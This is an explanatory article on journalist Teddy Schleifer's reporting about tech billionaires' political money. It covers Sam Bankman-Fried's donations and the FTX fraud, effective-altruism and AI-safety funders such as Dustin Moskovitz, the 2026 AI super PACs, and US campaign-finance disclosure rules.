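# Teddy Schleifer's reporting on tech money, AI safety funders and AI super PACs

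## Schleifer's career, his beat and the rules of political money

Theodore "Teddy" Schleifer is an American journalist who covers billionaires and their political influence for The New York Times. Before that, he spent about seven years reporting on how people who got rich in technology spend their money, first at the news site Recode and then at Puck, a subscription publication about power and money. His beat includes artificial intelligence because of the donors involved in it. In 2025 and 2026, AI executives, investors and companies began to finance rival election campaigns over how far the US government should regulate the technology. Other donors, worried about the risks of AI, had already been funding research and advocacy for years.

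The sums are large enough to matter to AI policy. Matt Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that two rival AI networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 congressional primaries alone. Money can also have an effect before anyone spends it. Politico reported in September 2026 that consultants were warning Democratic candidates not to talk about regulating AI. Michael Waldman (2026), in *$1 billion in Secret Cash Is Reshaping the Midterms*, relayed the reason, which was that voters would like the position but tech companies might suddenly put millions into the race. A voter who wonders why a candidate has gone quiet on AI would need to know who has money ready to spend, and public records show only part of that.

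### From Houston to the Times politics desk

Schleifer, a Princeton graduate, spent the summer of 2014 as an intern in the Times's Washington bureau. Elisabeth Bumiller, an editor there, advised him to go out into the country, learn the craft and then come back. He went to the Houston Chronicle, where he broke the news that Senator Ted Cruz would run for president in 2016, and then to CNN, where he covered Cruz's campaign and the big donors around it. David Halbfinger, the Times's political editor, gave this account in a memo announcing Schleifer's return, which Talking Biz News (2024) published.

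Schleifer got the idea for his beat at CNN. He told Michael Hartmann of the website Philanthropy Daily in 2021 that plenty of reporters in Washington covered money in politics, but few looked closely at what rich people in Silicon Valley gave. At Recode, in San Francisco, his colleagues covered the companies while he covered what happens after people make their money, including who manages it, how they think about taxes and what they feel obliged to do for the world. He left Recode in 2021, started a newsletter called The Stratosphere and became a founding partner of Puck.

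Puck sold subscriptions, so every week he had to write something people would pay for, and some of those people belonged to the circles he covered. His boss joked that billionaires read it to find out about their friends. That readership probably helped him get access, and it encouraged the inside detail that fills his work from those years. Much of that work concerned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom prosecutors later charged with campaign-finance fraud and other crimes. Schleifer rejoined the Times on June 3, 2024, to lead its campaign-finance coverage until that November's election and to work with the business and technology desks afterward. In 2026 WNYC's *Dark Money Midterms*, a radio discussion of that year's elections, introduced him as covering billionaires and their impact.

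### How he describes the beat

Schleifer described his work most fully in a May 2022 interview with The Six Fifty, a Bay Area publication (The Almanac also ran the interview). Everyone has opinions, he said, but the wealthy can act on theirs through politics, philanthropy and the taxes they do or don't pay. "I don't use the word billionaire influence as a negative," he said. He thinks people should understand and debate that power, and that his job is to supply the facts without steering the debate. In Halbfinger's memo, Schleifer describes his beat as one side of covering inequality. While other reporters write about the poor and the services they depend on, he writes about the very rich and the accountants, wealth managers and political advisers who surround them.

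In the same interview he criticized his own coverage, saying he thought it somewhat overstated the power of billionaires and understated that of the wider wealthy class. Someone worth $20 million or $30 million can give $50,000 to a candidate for a state legislature, hardly notice the expense, and perhaps decide the race. A later Times analysis, reported by Common Dreams, found that 300 billionaires and their families put about $3 billion into the 2024 federal elections. That was almost a fifth of the total, a very large share for so few families, but about four-fifths still came from everyone else. Shares of spending are also only a rough guide to power, since $50,000 goes much further in a statehouse race than in a presidential one.

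Schleifer also said in 2022, in a remark that matters more for AI, that it was a caricature to think tech donors mainly care about tech issues. He said they cared more about education, immigration and the climate, and weren't much invested in tech policy unless they ran a company, as Mark Zuckerberg does. It was often unclear which tech policy would suit them, since an investor in start-ups might well want the government to rein in the tech giants.

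Four years later, *Meet the Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into the Midterms* (2026), a Times ranking from August that the site RecentlyHeard reposted, listed the tech investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as the largest donors. Together with their venture capital firm, they had given $115.3 million to shape the rules on cryptocurrency and AI. The total covers all their federal giving, so it overstates what they spent on AI. Even so, it fits poorly with the picture of tech donors as focused on schools and the climate.

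It doesn't quite refute him, because he was talking about most tech donors and the ranking is by amount given. A few people with a direct stake can outspend thousands who give for other reasons. By the 2024 primaries, he had also begun to distinguish the donors with a stake. On Tech'ed Up's *Billionaires Playing Politics*, a podcast hosted by the former tech lobbyist Niki Christoff, he compared crypto donors to a refrigerator industry that wants pro-refrigerator politicians. He said they were after a return on investment and there was "no grand plot". That comparison fits one side of the AI money of 2026 fairly well. It fits the other side less well, because those donors want more regulation, and some of them come from an AI company that would be subject to it.

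### Following a $10 million gift

The route such money takes determines what Schleifer or anyone else can find out about it. Two court rulings in 2010 opened the widest route. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court lifted the ban on corporations and unions spending independently to elect or defeat candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a lower court allowed unlimited contributions to pay for such spending. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign-finance reports, defines an independent expenditure in its guidance on *Other filers* as paying for a message that expressly urges people to elect or defeat a particular candidate, without coordinating with any candidate. Congress and the regulators have made few major changes to campaign-finance policy in recent years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025).

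Suppose an investor decides on October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterms, to put $10 million into them.

She could give to candidates directly, but not much. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists a limit of $3,500 per candidate per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor can give one candidate $7,000 across the two. To give away $10 million at that rate, she would have needed more than 1,400 candidates, about three for every House and Senate seat on the ballot. Her gifts would also be public. According to the regulatory guide PolicyRisk, campaigns must name anyone who gives more than $200 in total, with their employer and occupation. In the last weeks before a vote, campaigns must also report any gift of $1,000 or more within 48 hours, so her $3,500 would be on the record well before election day.

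A super PAC could take the whole $10 million. This is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give money to candidates or parties or coordinate its advertising with them. It must report its donors to the FEC, though the original source of the money may stay hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The last regular report before the election ran only to October 14. The next covered October 15 to November 23, and committees filed it on December 3, a month after the vote. In a December article quoted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026), the Times described groups exploiting that gap by putting off visible moves until after October 14. The advertisements themselves become public sooner, because at that stage a super PAC must report independent expenditures within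 24 hours. So if she gave after October 14, voters could see that month that the group had bought $6 million of ads, but would not learn that she had paid for them until December, weeks after her $3,500 check to a candidate would have become public.

This one gift can be reported as three different numbers. If she tells a reporter in August that she will give $10 million, that is a pledge. When the super PAC records the $10 million arriving in October, that is a receipt. The $6 million it has spent by election day is an expenditure. News coverage of "a $10 million super PAC" can be referring to any of the three.

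If she wants to stay anonymous, she can give to a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named for a section of the tax code that must exist mainly to promote social welfare. It may campaign, but not as its primary activity. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that nobody is sure how to measure this and that critics fault the IRS for not issuing guidance. Many lawyers read the rule as allowing anything under half. On that reading, if her gift were the group's only money, the group could spend just under $5 million on elections and the rest on lobbying or on ads about AI that don't ask for a vote.

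The nonprofit generally doesn't have to name the donor to the public or the IRS. According to Ballotpedia, the Treasury announced in July 2018 that such groups would no longer have to list their donors on tax documents. They still have to report their political activity in an annual return. The return for 2026 is due in May 2027, or as late as November 2027 with an extension, a year after the election.

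The nonprofit can also pass money on to a super PAC, which then truthfully reports the nonprofit as its donor. Reporters use the term "dark money" for political spending whose original donors the public cannot see. Federal law lets super PACs accept gifts from nonprofits, trade groups, unions and shell companies that mostly don't have to name their own backers, according to a Washington Sun report quoted in Political Wire's *Super PACs Still Awash in 'Dark Money'* (2026). After the midterms, the Times found that at least $26 million behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs could be traced only to a nonprofit formed weeks before, according to the excerpt in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). A watchdog group filed a federal complaint.

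Dark money reached a record $1.9 billion in the 2024 election cycle, almost twice the previous record, according to Ian Vandewalker's *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure* (2026). Schleifer was one of the reporters on the August 31, 2026, Times article that found $1 billion in dark money in the midterms, with two months still to go. Vandewalker and Waldman both work at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter disclosure, but the center and its opponents disagree mostly about whether donors should have a right to anonymity, and much less about whether the money exists.

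### Effective altruism and AI safety money

Some of the donors in Schleifer's reporting came to politics through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, and at first favored cheap, well-tested measures such as mosquito nets against malaria. Some members chose highly paid careers in order to give the money away. Many still work on malaria, but others came to think that preventing a catastrophe would do even more good, because even a small cut in the chance of human extinction is an enormous benefit when multiplied by all the lives at stake. Critics reply that nobody knows these probabilities, and that numbers this large can be made to justify almost anything. AI was high on the list of possible catastrophes, and the movement became a major source of money for AI safety, meaning research on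 making AI systems behave as their developers intend and advocacy for rules to limit severe risks. The best-known of these funders is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Many people who fund AI safety are not effective altruists.

Charities may not take part in election campaigns, so a grant to a research institute and a donation to a super PAC appear in separate records, even when the same person makes both for the same reason. Schleifer covered philanthropy and politics as one beat, so he could connect the two.

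### What his evidence can show

He does this with three kinds of evidence: interviews and insider estimates, filings and company statements, and confidential sources.

Interviews are the best way to learn why somebody gives, since forms don't record motives, but they are also where donors can most easily flatter themselves. Schleifer told Hartmann that he met a lot of "doublespeak" from wealthy people who welcomed scrutiny until they were subjected to it. He also warned Christoff against assuming a grand strategy, because some donors see an advertisement and send a million dollars. His own estimates often rest on small signs. When a donor hires full-time political staff, for example, he expects that person to spend more than $10 million per election cycle. That seems a sensible rule of thumb, but insiders' forecasts can be badly wrong. On the same podcast he was "very skeptical" that Elon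 Musk would ever take up formal political giving. By May 2024 Halbfinger was crediting him with the news that Musk and others were devising ways to support Donald Trump, and the Times ranking of August 2026 lists Musk at $90.5 million for the midterms.

Filings are much firmer evidence. Committees submit them under legal penalty, and anyone can check the amounts and dates. They establish receipts and expenditures but not motives, and they don't show who gave to a nonprofit. They can also skew coverage toward whatever the law makes public. Schleifer conceded to Christoff that reporters concentrate on people who give because giving is reported, while some of the rich have great influence "without giving a cent". Company statements can fill in part of what the forms leave out, such as a gift to a 501(c)(4). But the company chooses what to announce, when to announce it and how to word it, and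 the sum may be a pledge that no committee has yet received.

Confidential sources can reveal a plan months before any filing, or a donor who will never appear in one. The Times ranking's entry for Musk gives a figure of $90.5 million from contribution records, then adds, without naming a source, that he had authorized his super PAC to spend at least $100 million more. Readers can look up the first figure today, but they have to trust the paper on the second until the spending appears in the records. Whoever provided that figure may have wanted rivals or candidates to hear it. If the money goes into a 501(c)(4) instead, there may never be a public document showing whether the source was right.

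## Interviews and insider estimates: Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and effective altruism

Schleifer first spoke to Sam Bankman-Fried in September 2020, off the record. Schleifer recalled on Newcomer's *SBF in Shambles* (2022), a podcast episode about Bankman-Fried's downfall, that Bankman-Fried was starting to make large political donations and almost nobody in politics had heard of him. Bankman-Fried ran FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrency, and had earlier founded Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm. He was also an effective altruist who said he was making money in order to give it away. According to Jewish Insider's *The young crypto billionaire who wants to change political fundraising* (2021), his first political gift was $350,000 to Vote Tripling PAC, less than two months before the 2020 election. That year he and Alameda also gave $10 million to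 a Democratic super PAC.

Earlier in 2020, at Recode, Schleifer had revealed the existence of Mind the Gap, a network that advises wealthy donors on which Democrats and voter-turnout groups to fund. Bankman-Fried's mother, the Stanford law professor Barbara Fried, was one of its founders.

Schleifer's Recode interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, *How a crypto billionaire decided to become one of Biden's biggest donors* (March 2021), introduced him as a man who used math for everything. *The notorious S.B.F.* (February 2022), published in Puck, presented him as the epitome of a new generation of megadonors.

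### The Oregon race and the question of motive

That spring Bankman-Fried backed Carrick Flynn, a long-shot Democratic candidate for a new congressional seat in Oregon. By late April Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, had spent more than $7 million on the race. OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted half as much outside spending. Flynn lost the primary badly. Schleifer put the final cost at $12 million in July and roughly $13.5 million in November.

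People in Oregon wanted to know why Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, cared about their district. Schleifer gave his answer on Newcomer's *SBF Plays Crypto Savior* (2022) in July 2022, four months before FTX failed. He divided Bankman-Fried's political work into two "buckets". The first was ordinary corporate lobbying, including a couple of million dollars for a crypto super PAC that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also funded. The second was effective altruist causes such as preventing pandemics, and he included Bankman-Fried's support for Flynn in it. He added that Bankman-Fried's critics didn't believe the two were separate, and he wondered whether a politician who wanted to keep Bankman-Fried's favor could separate them either.

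Prosecutors' later account of the motives covers both. They said the donations were meant to raise Bankman-Fried's standing in Washington, promote FTX, and win over candidates who could help pass laws that suited his companies or his "personal agenda". This doesn't show that his interest in pandemics was fake, but it suggests that Schleifer's doubt about the recipients was better founded than the neat division he started from.

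On the same July podcast, after crypto prices had crashed, Schleifer said he was curious how much of any crypto billionaire's wealth was really available to spend, and whether the fall in Bankman-Fried's net worth would affect his giving. An honest answer would have exposed the fraud, but the evidence was in bank records that no political reporter could see.

### How he got to $100 million

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Later that month, in a conversation published in Puck, the editor Jon Kelly asked Schleifer to explain an estimate that Bankman-Fried had spent around $100 million on politics. Schleifer said the figure was "up to" $100 million over three years and was based on "some reporting and informed speculation", then listed its parts.

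| Part | Amount | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed contributions in the 2022 cycle | about $40 million | Federal filings |
| Super PAC gift in 2020, made with Alameda | $10 million | Federal filings |
| California ballot measure on pandemics | $12 million | Ballot committees must report large donors to the state |
| Guarding Against Pandemics in 2021 | "most" of about $22 million | The revenue came from Schleifer's reporting; Bankman-Fried's share was a guess |

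Guarding Against Pandemics was a 501(c)(4) that Bankman-Fried's brother, Gabe, ran in Washington. Schleifer pointed out that it had other donors, so outsiders could not tell how much of its money came from Sam.

Even if all of the group's $22 million came from Bankman-Fried, the list adds up to only $84 million. Schleifer's own subtotal was "north of $80 million", which assumes that Bankman-Fried supplied more than $18 million of the $22 million. Nothing on the list accounts for the last $16 million to $20 million. The group's 2022 revenue, which Schleifer left out, could explain the gap. Give Freely, a charity directory, puts that revenue at $23.7 million. If Bankman-Fried supplied the same share as Schleifer assumed for 2021, the total comes to about $100 million. This is a guess based on Schleifer's guess, though, and some of the nonprofit's money may have paid for things already on the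 list.

The filings weren't perfectly reliable either. Protect Our Future at first reported $14 million from Prime Trust, a financial technology company in Nevada. After Politico published that, a Prime Trust spokesperson called to say the money wasn't the company's, according to the Politico story that Election Law Blog quoted.

Such an estimate would normally be impossible to check, but at Bankman-Fried's fraud trial in October 2023, prosecutors put internal records of the donations into evidence. His own list came to more than $133 million, of which $119 million was political, CryptoSlate reported. Schleifer's ceiling was therefore about a sixth too low, and his itemized total was short by at least $35 million. That is fairly good for an outsider's estimate of partly secret spending, made within weeks of the collapse. An underestimate was also to be expected, since the gifts he was most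 likely to miss were the undisclosed ones.

### What he told each party

Schleifer used his accounting to dispute claims on both sides. He said Republicans were wrong to call Bankman-Fried the second-biggest donor to Joe Biden in 2020, though his own Recode headline had called Bankman-Fried one of the biggest, a weaker claim that Republicans could still use. He also thought they exaggerated how much the Democratic establishment had received in 2022. Of the $40 million in disclosed money, $27 million had gone to Bankman-Fried's own super PAC for use in Democratic primaries, and about half of that was for Flynn. Many Democrats had sought his money, but few had received any. Schleifer said they were obsessed with what he might give in later years, and he therefore thought their fear of contagion was somewhat overblown too.

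He was impatient with reporters who were pressing members of Congress to give away the $2,900 checks they had received, which he called "basically a pittance" next to $100 million. The checks were small by comparison, but they mattered legally because a donor who has reached the limit for a candidate can benefit from having friends write checks for him. Prosecutors would soon accuse Bankman-Fried of arranging such donations.

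Bankman-Fried also exaggerated his political giving. *SBF says he secretly donated to Republicans as much as Democrats* (Mendoza, 2022), published by Semafor, reports an interview in which he said he had given both parties about the same amount and that all the Republican money was dark. Schleifer didn't believe it. In a Puck story a few days later, excerpted in Political Wire's *Sam Bankman-Fried's McConnell Money Tickle* (2022), he wrote that an adviser to Bankman-Fried had told one of his sources the claim was "flatly untrue". But Schleifer had also learned that Bankman-Fried's aides had moved "major money" to groups aligned with Republican leaders late in the campaign, and that some of it was undisclosed. (The excerpt assigns the $40 million in disclosed giving to the 2020 cycle, evidently a slip for 2022.)

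The trial confirmed the part about undisclosed money. Bankman-Fried had wired $10 million in August 2022 to One Nation, a nonprofit aligned with Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate. In *Mitch McConnell-tied dark money group bolstered by millions from FTX fraudsters*, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington matched the payment to the nonprofit's tax return and found a second gift there, $5.5 million from FTX executive Ryan Salame.

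### Salame's "own money"

Schleifer had brought up Salame in November to show that FTX money also went to Republicans. Schleifer said Salame had set up a super PAC, American Dream Federal Action, and put $24 million "of his own money" behind Republican candidates. Federal records seemed to support this account. Salame had personally given nearly $23 million, almost all of it to Republicans and right-leaning committees, according to Blockworks' *Not Just Democrats*.

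Those records listed the correct amounts but misidentified the source of the money. In February 2023 prosecutors alleged that two unnamed associates of Bankman-Fried had acted as straw donors, people who give someone else's money under their own names. Fortune (2023) reported that one of them, who "publicly aligned himself with conservatives", was probably Salame. The money came from Alameda bank accounts that held FTX customers' deposits. An internal Alameda spreadsheet listed more than $100 million in political contributions, but the Federal Election Commission had no record of Alameda giving anything during the 2022 midterms.

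Salame pleaded guilty that September to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions and to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. He had told a confidant that Bankman-Fried hoped the donations would "weed out" anti-crypto lawmakers in both parties, according to the Irish Examiner's *Former Bankman-Fried lieutenant Salame pleads guilty to illegal campaign contributions* (2023). In May 2024 a judge sentenced him to 90 months in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said in *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison* (2024) that he and his co-conspirators had together made more than 300 unlawful contributions worth tens of millions of dollars, either in a straw donor's name or with corporate funds. Salame has since told the writer Molly White in an interview that he didn't commit the crimes.

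The strongest evidence about customers' money comes from the trial. Nishad Singh, FTX's former engineering chief, testified that he had helped direct customer funds to the company's own purposes, including political donations, as Schwartz reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried insider Nishad Singh testifies* (2023). Peter Easton, an accounting expert who testified for the prosecution, traced $9 billion in missing customer money to investments, real estate, charity and politics, according to the Press Herald.

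So "his own money" was wrong, or at least Schleifer couldn't have known it from a filing. A donor report lists the name on a contribution, and he had treated it as showing whose money it was. His answer did include the clue. He reported that some of Bankman-Fried's personal political advisers had counseled Salame on how to give to Republicans, and he concluded that "a lot of FTX cash" had gone to both parties. But when he asked himself whether the political projects might also have been mismanaged, he said he had no reason to believe so yet.

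By late December, Schleifer had written about what Puck's weekly digest called the "emerging mystery" of Bankman-Fried's campaign-finance troubles. He also wrote repeatedly that insiders had told him Tyler Deaton, a political operative, guided Salame's giving, according to Queens Ledger's *New York Solidarity Network, a State-Level Mini-AIPAC*. Advising a donor isn't an offense, and the reports don't establish that Deaton knew where the money came from.

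The Salame case also makes Bankman-Fried's boast about equal giving look less absurd than it did in 2022. Salame's disclosed $23 million and the $15.5 million for One Nation put about $38 million on the Republican side, while Bankman-Fried openly gave $40 million, almost entirely to Democrats. Bankman-Fried also gave Democrats undisclosed money, so the totals were probably not equal. But the gap was much smaller than Schleifer's sources led him to think, and it was hard to see while everyone counted Salame as a separate donor.

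Some of the money remains untraced even after a criminal trial. The FTX spreadsheet listed $100,000 for a nonprofit called Liberty Champions, in support of someone named Lee. No such nonprofit turned up in public databases, but a super PAC with the same name, which backed Senator Mike Lee of Utah, reported receiving $100,000 from a different nonprofit a few days later. In *Did FTX channel a political contribution through a little-known dark money group*, CREW raised the possibility that this was the same money but could not prove it.

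### Moskovitz, Biden and AI safety

Bankman-Fried's fall left effective altruism without its most famous donor. His philanthropic fund had claimed more than $160 million in commitments, and in November 2022 Schleifer reported that Bankman-Fried's side was in talks with Dustin Moskovitz about rescuing some of the projects left without a funder.

Moskovitz had been a donor for longer and was much more reluctant. He gave $20 million to groups backing Hillary Clinton in 2016, but wrote in an essay at the time that he and his wife had reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections. In 2020 Schleifer reported at Recode that Moskovitz had given at least $22 million to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Biden.

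Schleifer (2024), in *DustinBucks*, published by Puck, was the first to report that Biden met Moskovitz at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco in February 2024. Moskovitz had probably done more than any other donor to put Biden in the White House, Schleifer wrote, but the two had never met before. The stated subject was AI safety, which had absorbed Moskovitz for a year or two. Schleifer thought the real subject was whether Moskovitz and his wife would pay for another campaign. Citing unnamed sources, he reported that they gave at least one check for $929,000 soon afterward. A check that size is legal because a joint fundraising committee can divide it among the candidate and many party committees, each with its own limit. Those committees file reports, so anyone could later verify the amount.

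Moskovitz would quite likely have given in 2024 even without his interest in AI safety. He had given tens of millions of dollars to defeat Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020, before AI safety took up so much of his time. The meeting did give him the president's attention on a subject he cared about, but his earlier giving makes it less likely that the check was meant to buy influence over AI policy.

Moskovitz spent more than $50 million to elect Biden in 2020, and Schleifer wrote that the real figure, including dark money, was "probably more like twice that, I'm told". The summary above the article put it at "up to $100 million". Schleifer had given the same upper limit for Bankman-Fried, but this estimate, the largest figure in the story, has less support because he published no breakdown. It probably can't be checked, because Moskovitz was giving legally. Bankman-Fried's secret giving became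 public because he committed crimes and prosecutors seized the records.

None of this is AI safety funding in the usual sense. Schleifer described the couple as having $25 billion to give away through Open Philanthropy, but that was the size of their fortune, not an amount they had already granted to AI researchers or anyone else. Open Philanthropy's grants are easier to follow than the political giving because it publishes a database with their recipients, causes and amounts. The database covers AI safety alongside very different causes such as farm animal welfare, which includes a $10 million grant to the Good Food Institute in 2021. It also includes a grant for the California pandemic ballot measure that Bankman-Fried had backed with $12 million, though supporting a vote on a law is different from donating to Biden.

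### An "EA-sympathetic journalist"

Much of this reporting depended on people inside effective altruism who were willing to talk. As FTX collapsed, Schleifer posted a story on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and introduced himself as a "longtime lurker, EA-sympathetic journalist". He acknowledged the community's worry and offered to talk to anyone anonymously or off the record.

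The few replies were mixed. One person reminded readers that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a leading organization in the movement, had advice on dealing with journalists. Another accepted the point but said this was a good journalist whose latest story was "pretty balanced and accurate". A third thanked him.

Schleifer's closeness to insiders gave him information that outsiders didn't have. He knew how much money Guarding Against Pandemics had taken in, he reported that Gabe Bankman-Fried was looking for new money to keep it alive, and he and his colleagues broke the news that Barbara Fried had stepped down from Mind the Gap. He could also compare insiders' accounts. Bankman-Fried had once told him that he "consulted" for Mind the Gap, while the network said he had never had an official role. Schleifer printed both versions and admitted that he didn't know how much of the hundreds of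 millions of dollars the network had moved was Bankman-Fried's. Sympathy didn't stop him from reporting facts that were awkward for the press, either. Reason noted that on the day of the bankruptcy he posted a list of news organizations that had received Bankman-Fried's grants, including Vox, the home of Schleifer's old site Recode.

A reporter who relies on a donor's circle learns what the circle knows and believes, but risks missing what it has no reason to ask. Schleifer's sources could tell him which groups were getting money, but they didn't tell him that the money belonged to FTX's customers, and many of them probably didn't know. Eric Newcomer, who co-hosted both podcasts, argued that journalists, himself included, had gone easy on Bankman-Fried because his politics, family and philosophy made him the kind of billionaire they liked.

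Newcomer's co-host, Tom Dotan, asked Schleifer whether he felt partly responsible for building up Bankman-Fried's reputation. Schleifer replied that coverage always helps the people it covers, and that a donor who was headlining congressional retreats was news. "I don't think that much about the consequences of my reporting," he said, adding that he didn't mean this callously. This is a reasonable defense of covering Bankman-Fried at all, but a weaker defense of how he did it, since a reporter can decide that someone is newsworthy and still ask where the money comes from. Schleifer said he wasn't an expert on crypto, which was true, and the business reporters who were supposed to be experts had mostly missed the fraud too.

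Schleifer interviewed Bankman-Fried again after the collapse and asked some hard questions, including whether a person who had caused so much pain deserved to go to jail. But he was kinder about a recent remark that had shocked many effective altruists, in which Bankman-Fried dismissed ethical talk in business as a "dumb game that we woke Westerners play". Schleifer himself said he understood this to mean corporate social responsibility, not effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried agreed.

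## Filings and company statements: Leading the Future and Meta

The AI industry's biggest political donations were easier to check than Bankman-Fried's, because the donors announced sums in advance and most of the money went to groups that had to report it. On August 26, 2025, The New York Times published "Silicon Valley Pledges $200 Million to New Pro-A.I. Super PACs". The Wall Street Journal had been the first to report the launch of the larger group, Leading the Future, a network that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry and opposes those who want stricter rules.

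The $200 million was an upper limit, and most of it had been pledged but not yet paid. TelecomLive's *Rise of AI lobby in Silicon Valley*, a short summary of the same commitments, listed $50 million for Leading the Future from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded. OpenAI president and co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, accounted for another $50 million, bringing the total to half of the $200 million. The rest depended on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which had put tens of millions of dollars into a separate group in California.

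| Donor | Commitment in August 2025 | Money recorded later |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | $50 million to Leading the Future | Probably about $50 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million to Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Meta | Tens of millions to a California group | $20 million to that group and $45 million to another |

### What the donors paid

The Brockmans each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to federal records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*. They gave the same amounts to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. On September 30, 2026, the Times reported that Greg Brockman would not pay the rest of what he had promised Leading the Future (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He told OpenAI's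 staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and that the whole thing was "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

For a year, the couple had given only half of what they pledged, though the unpaid half may still have made some candidates wary of talking about AI regulation.

Andreessen Horowitz seems to have paid its full pledge to Leading the Future. Public Citizen, a nonprofit that tracks corporate money in politics, counted $50.1 million in corporate gifts to the super PAC. That figure excludes the Brockmans, who gave as individuals, and no other company is known to have promised close to that much. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from the firm and its two founders. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz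 Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) attributed the same $25 million to the two men. Whether the money came from a company or its executives matters little here, but it matters a good deal in OpenAI's case.

The network's own totals are harder to interpret. Leading the Future said it raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to an Axios report summarized in Techmeme's *Pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future has raised $125M+ in 2025*. In April 2026 it put the total for itself and its affiliates at more than $140 million. The increase was about $15 million, although the super PAC alone had just recorded $25 million in new gifts. Both totals are rounded, and the earlier one probably included pledges. The network also has a nonprofit arm that doesn't publish its donors, so nobody can reconstruct either total from filings.

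Leading the Future's filings show that it had about $51 million at the end of March 2026. It sent $20 million to its affiliates over the next three months and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. New gifts that spring therefore only slightly exceeded its other expenses.

### Fairshake's example

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections. Sledge described how Fairshake raised a very large fund, attacked candidates who favored strict crypto rules and helped friendly ones in both parties. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,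 2025). After a few defeats like these, a group may not need to attack anyone else, because other politicians can see that they might lose if they oppose it.

The two efforts also share people and money. Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, is a Fairshake spokesman. Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that was central to the crypto campaign, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it*.

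The AI donors who want more regulation also learned from crypto. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign-finance law, describes a small set of donors "closely tracking" the crypto model, including people and companies from both camps. Together, these donors had given more than $180 million. Public First, the rival network, started months after Leading the Future in order to counter it, and it also has separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans.

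This method may work less well for AI than it did for crypto. Few voters had strong feelings about crypto, so Fairshake's backing did candidates little harm. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that person. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI rules, commissioned the poll, and most voters never learn who paid for an ad, but these caveats seem unlikely to explain the whole result.

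### How the network works

Leading the Future collects most of the money and passes it to two other super PACs. Think Big spends in Democratic primaries and American Mission in Republican ones. In the first quarter of 2026, each received $5 million from the parent group, which also sent $3 million to a state committee in Florida. Each transfer appears again in the records as a receipt of the affiliate, so the three main committees' receipts for that quarter add up to at least $35 million, although donors gave Leading the Future only $25 million.

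Having one committee for each party allows the network to say opposite things to different voters. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, a report for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as having "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican whom the network also backed, called him a "MAGA warrior". A donor who wants friends in both parties has no reason to mind the contradiction, but a voter who saw only one of these ads would be badly misled about what its sponsor wanted.

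Nathan Leamer, who heads the network's 501(c)(4), Build American AI, oversaw a $10 million ad campaign for federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws. Transformer also relayed a report that Leamer was at the White House shortly before Trump endorsed preemption in November 2025.

### The argument for one national rulebook

Moffatt and Vlasto say a "patchwork" of state rules would slow the spread of AI, keep American workers from benefiting and help China. They say they want a national framework that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, has made a similar case about economic strength and national security.

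The practical part of this argument is sound. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount*. Most bills never become law, but even a few dozen conflicting laws would burden a company that offers the same product everywhere, and the burden would be heavier for a start-up than for OpenAI.

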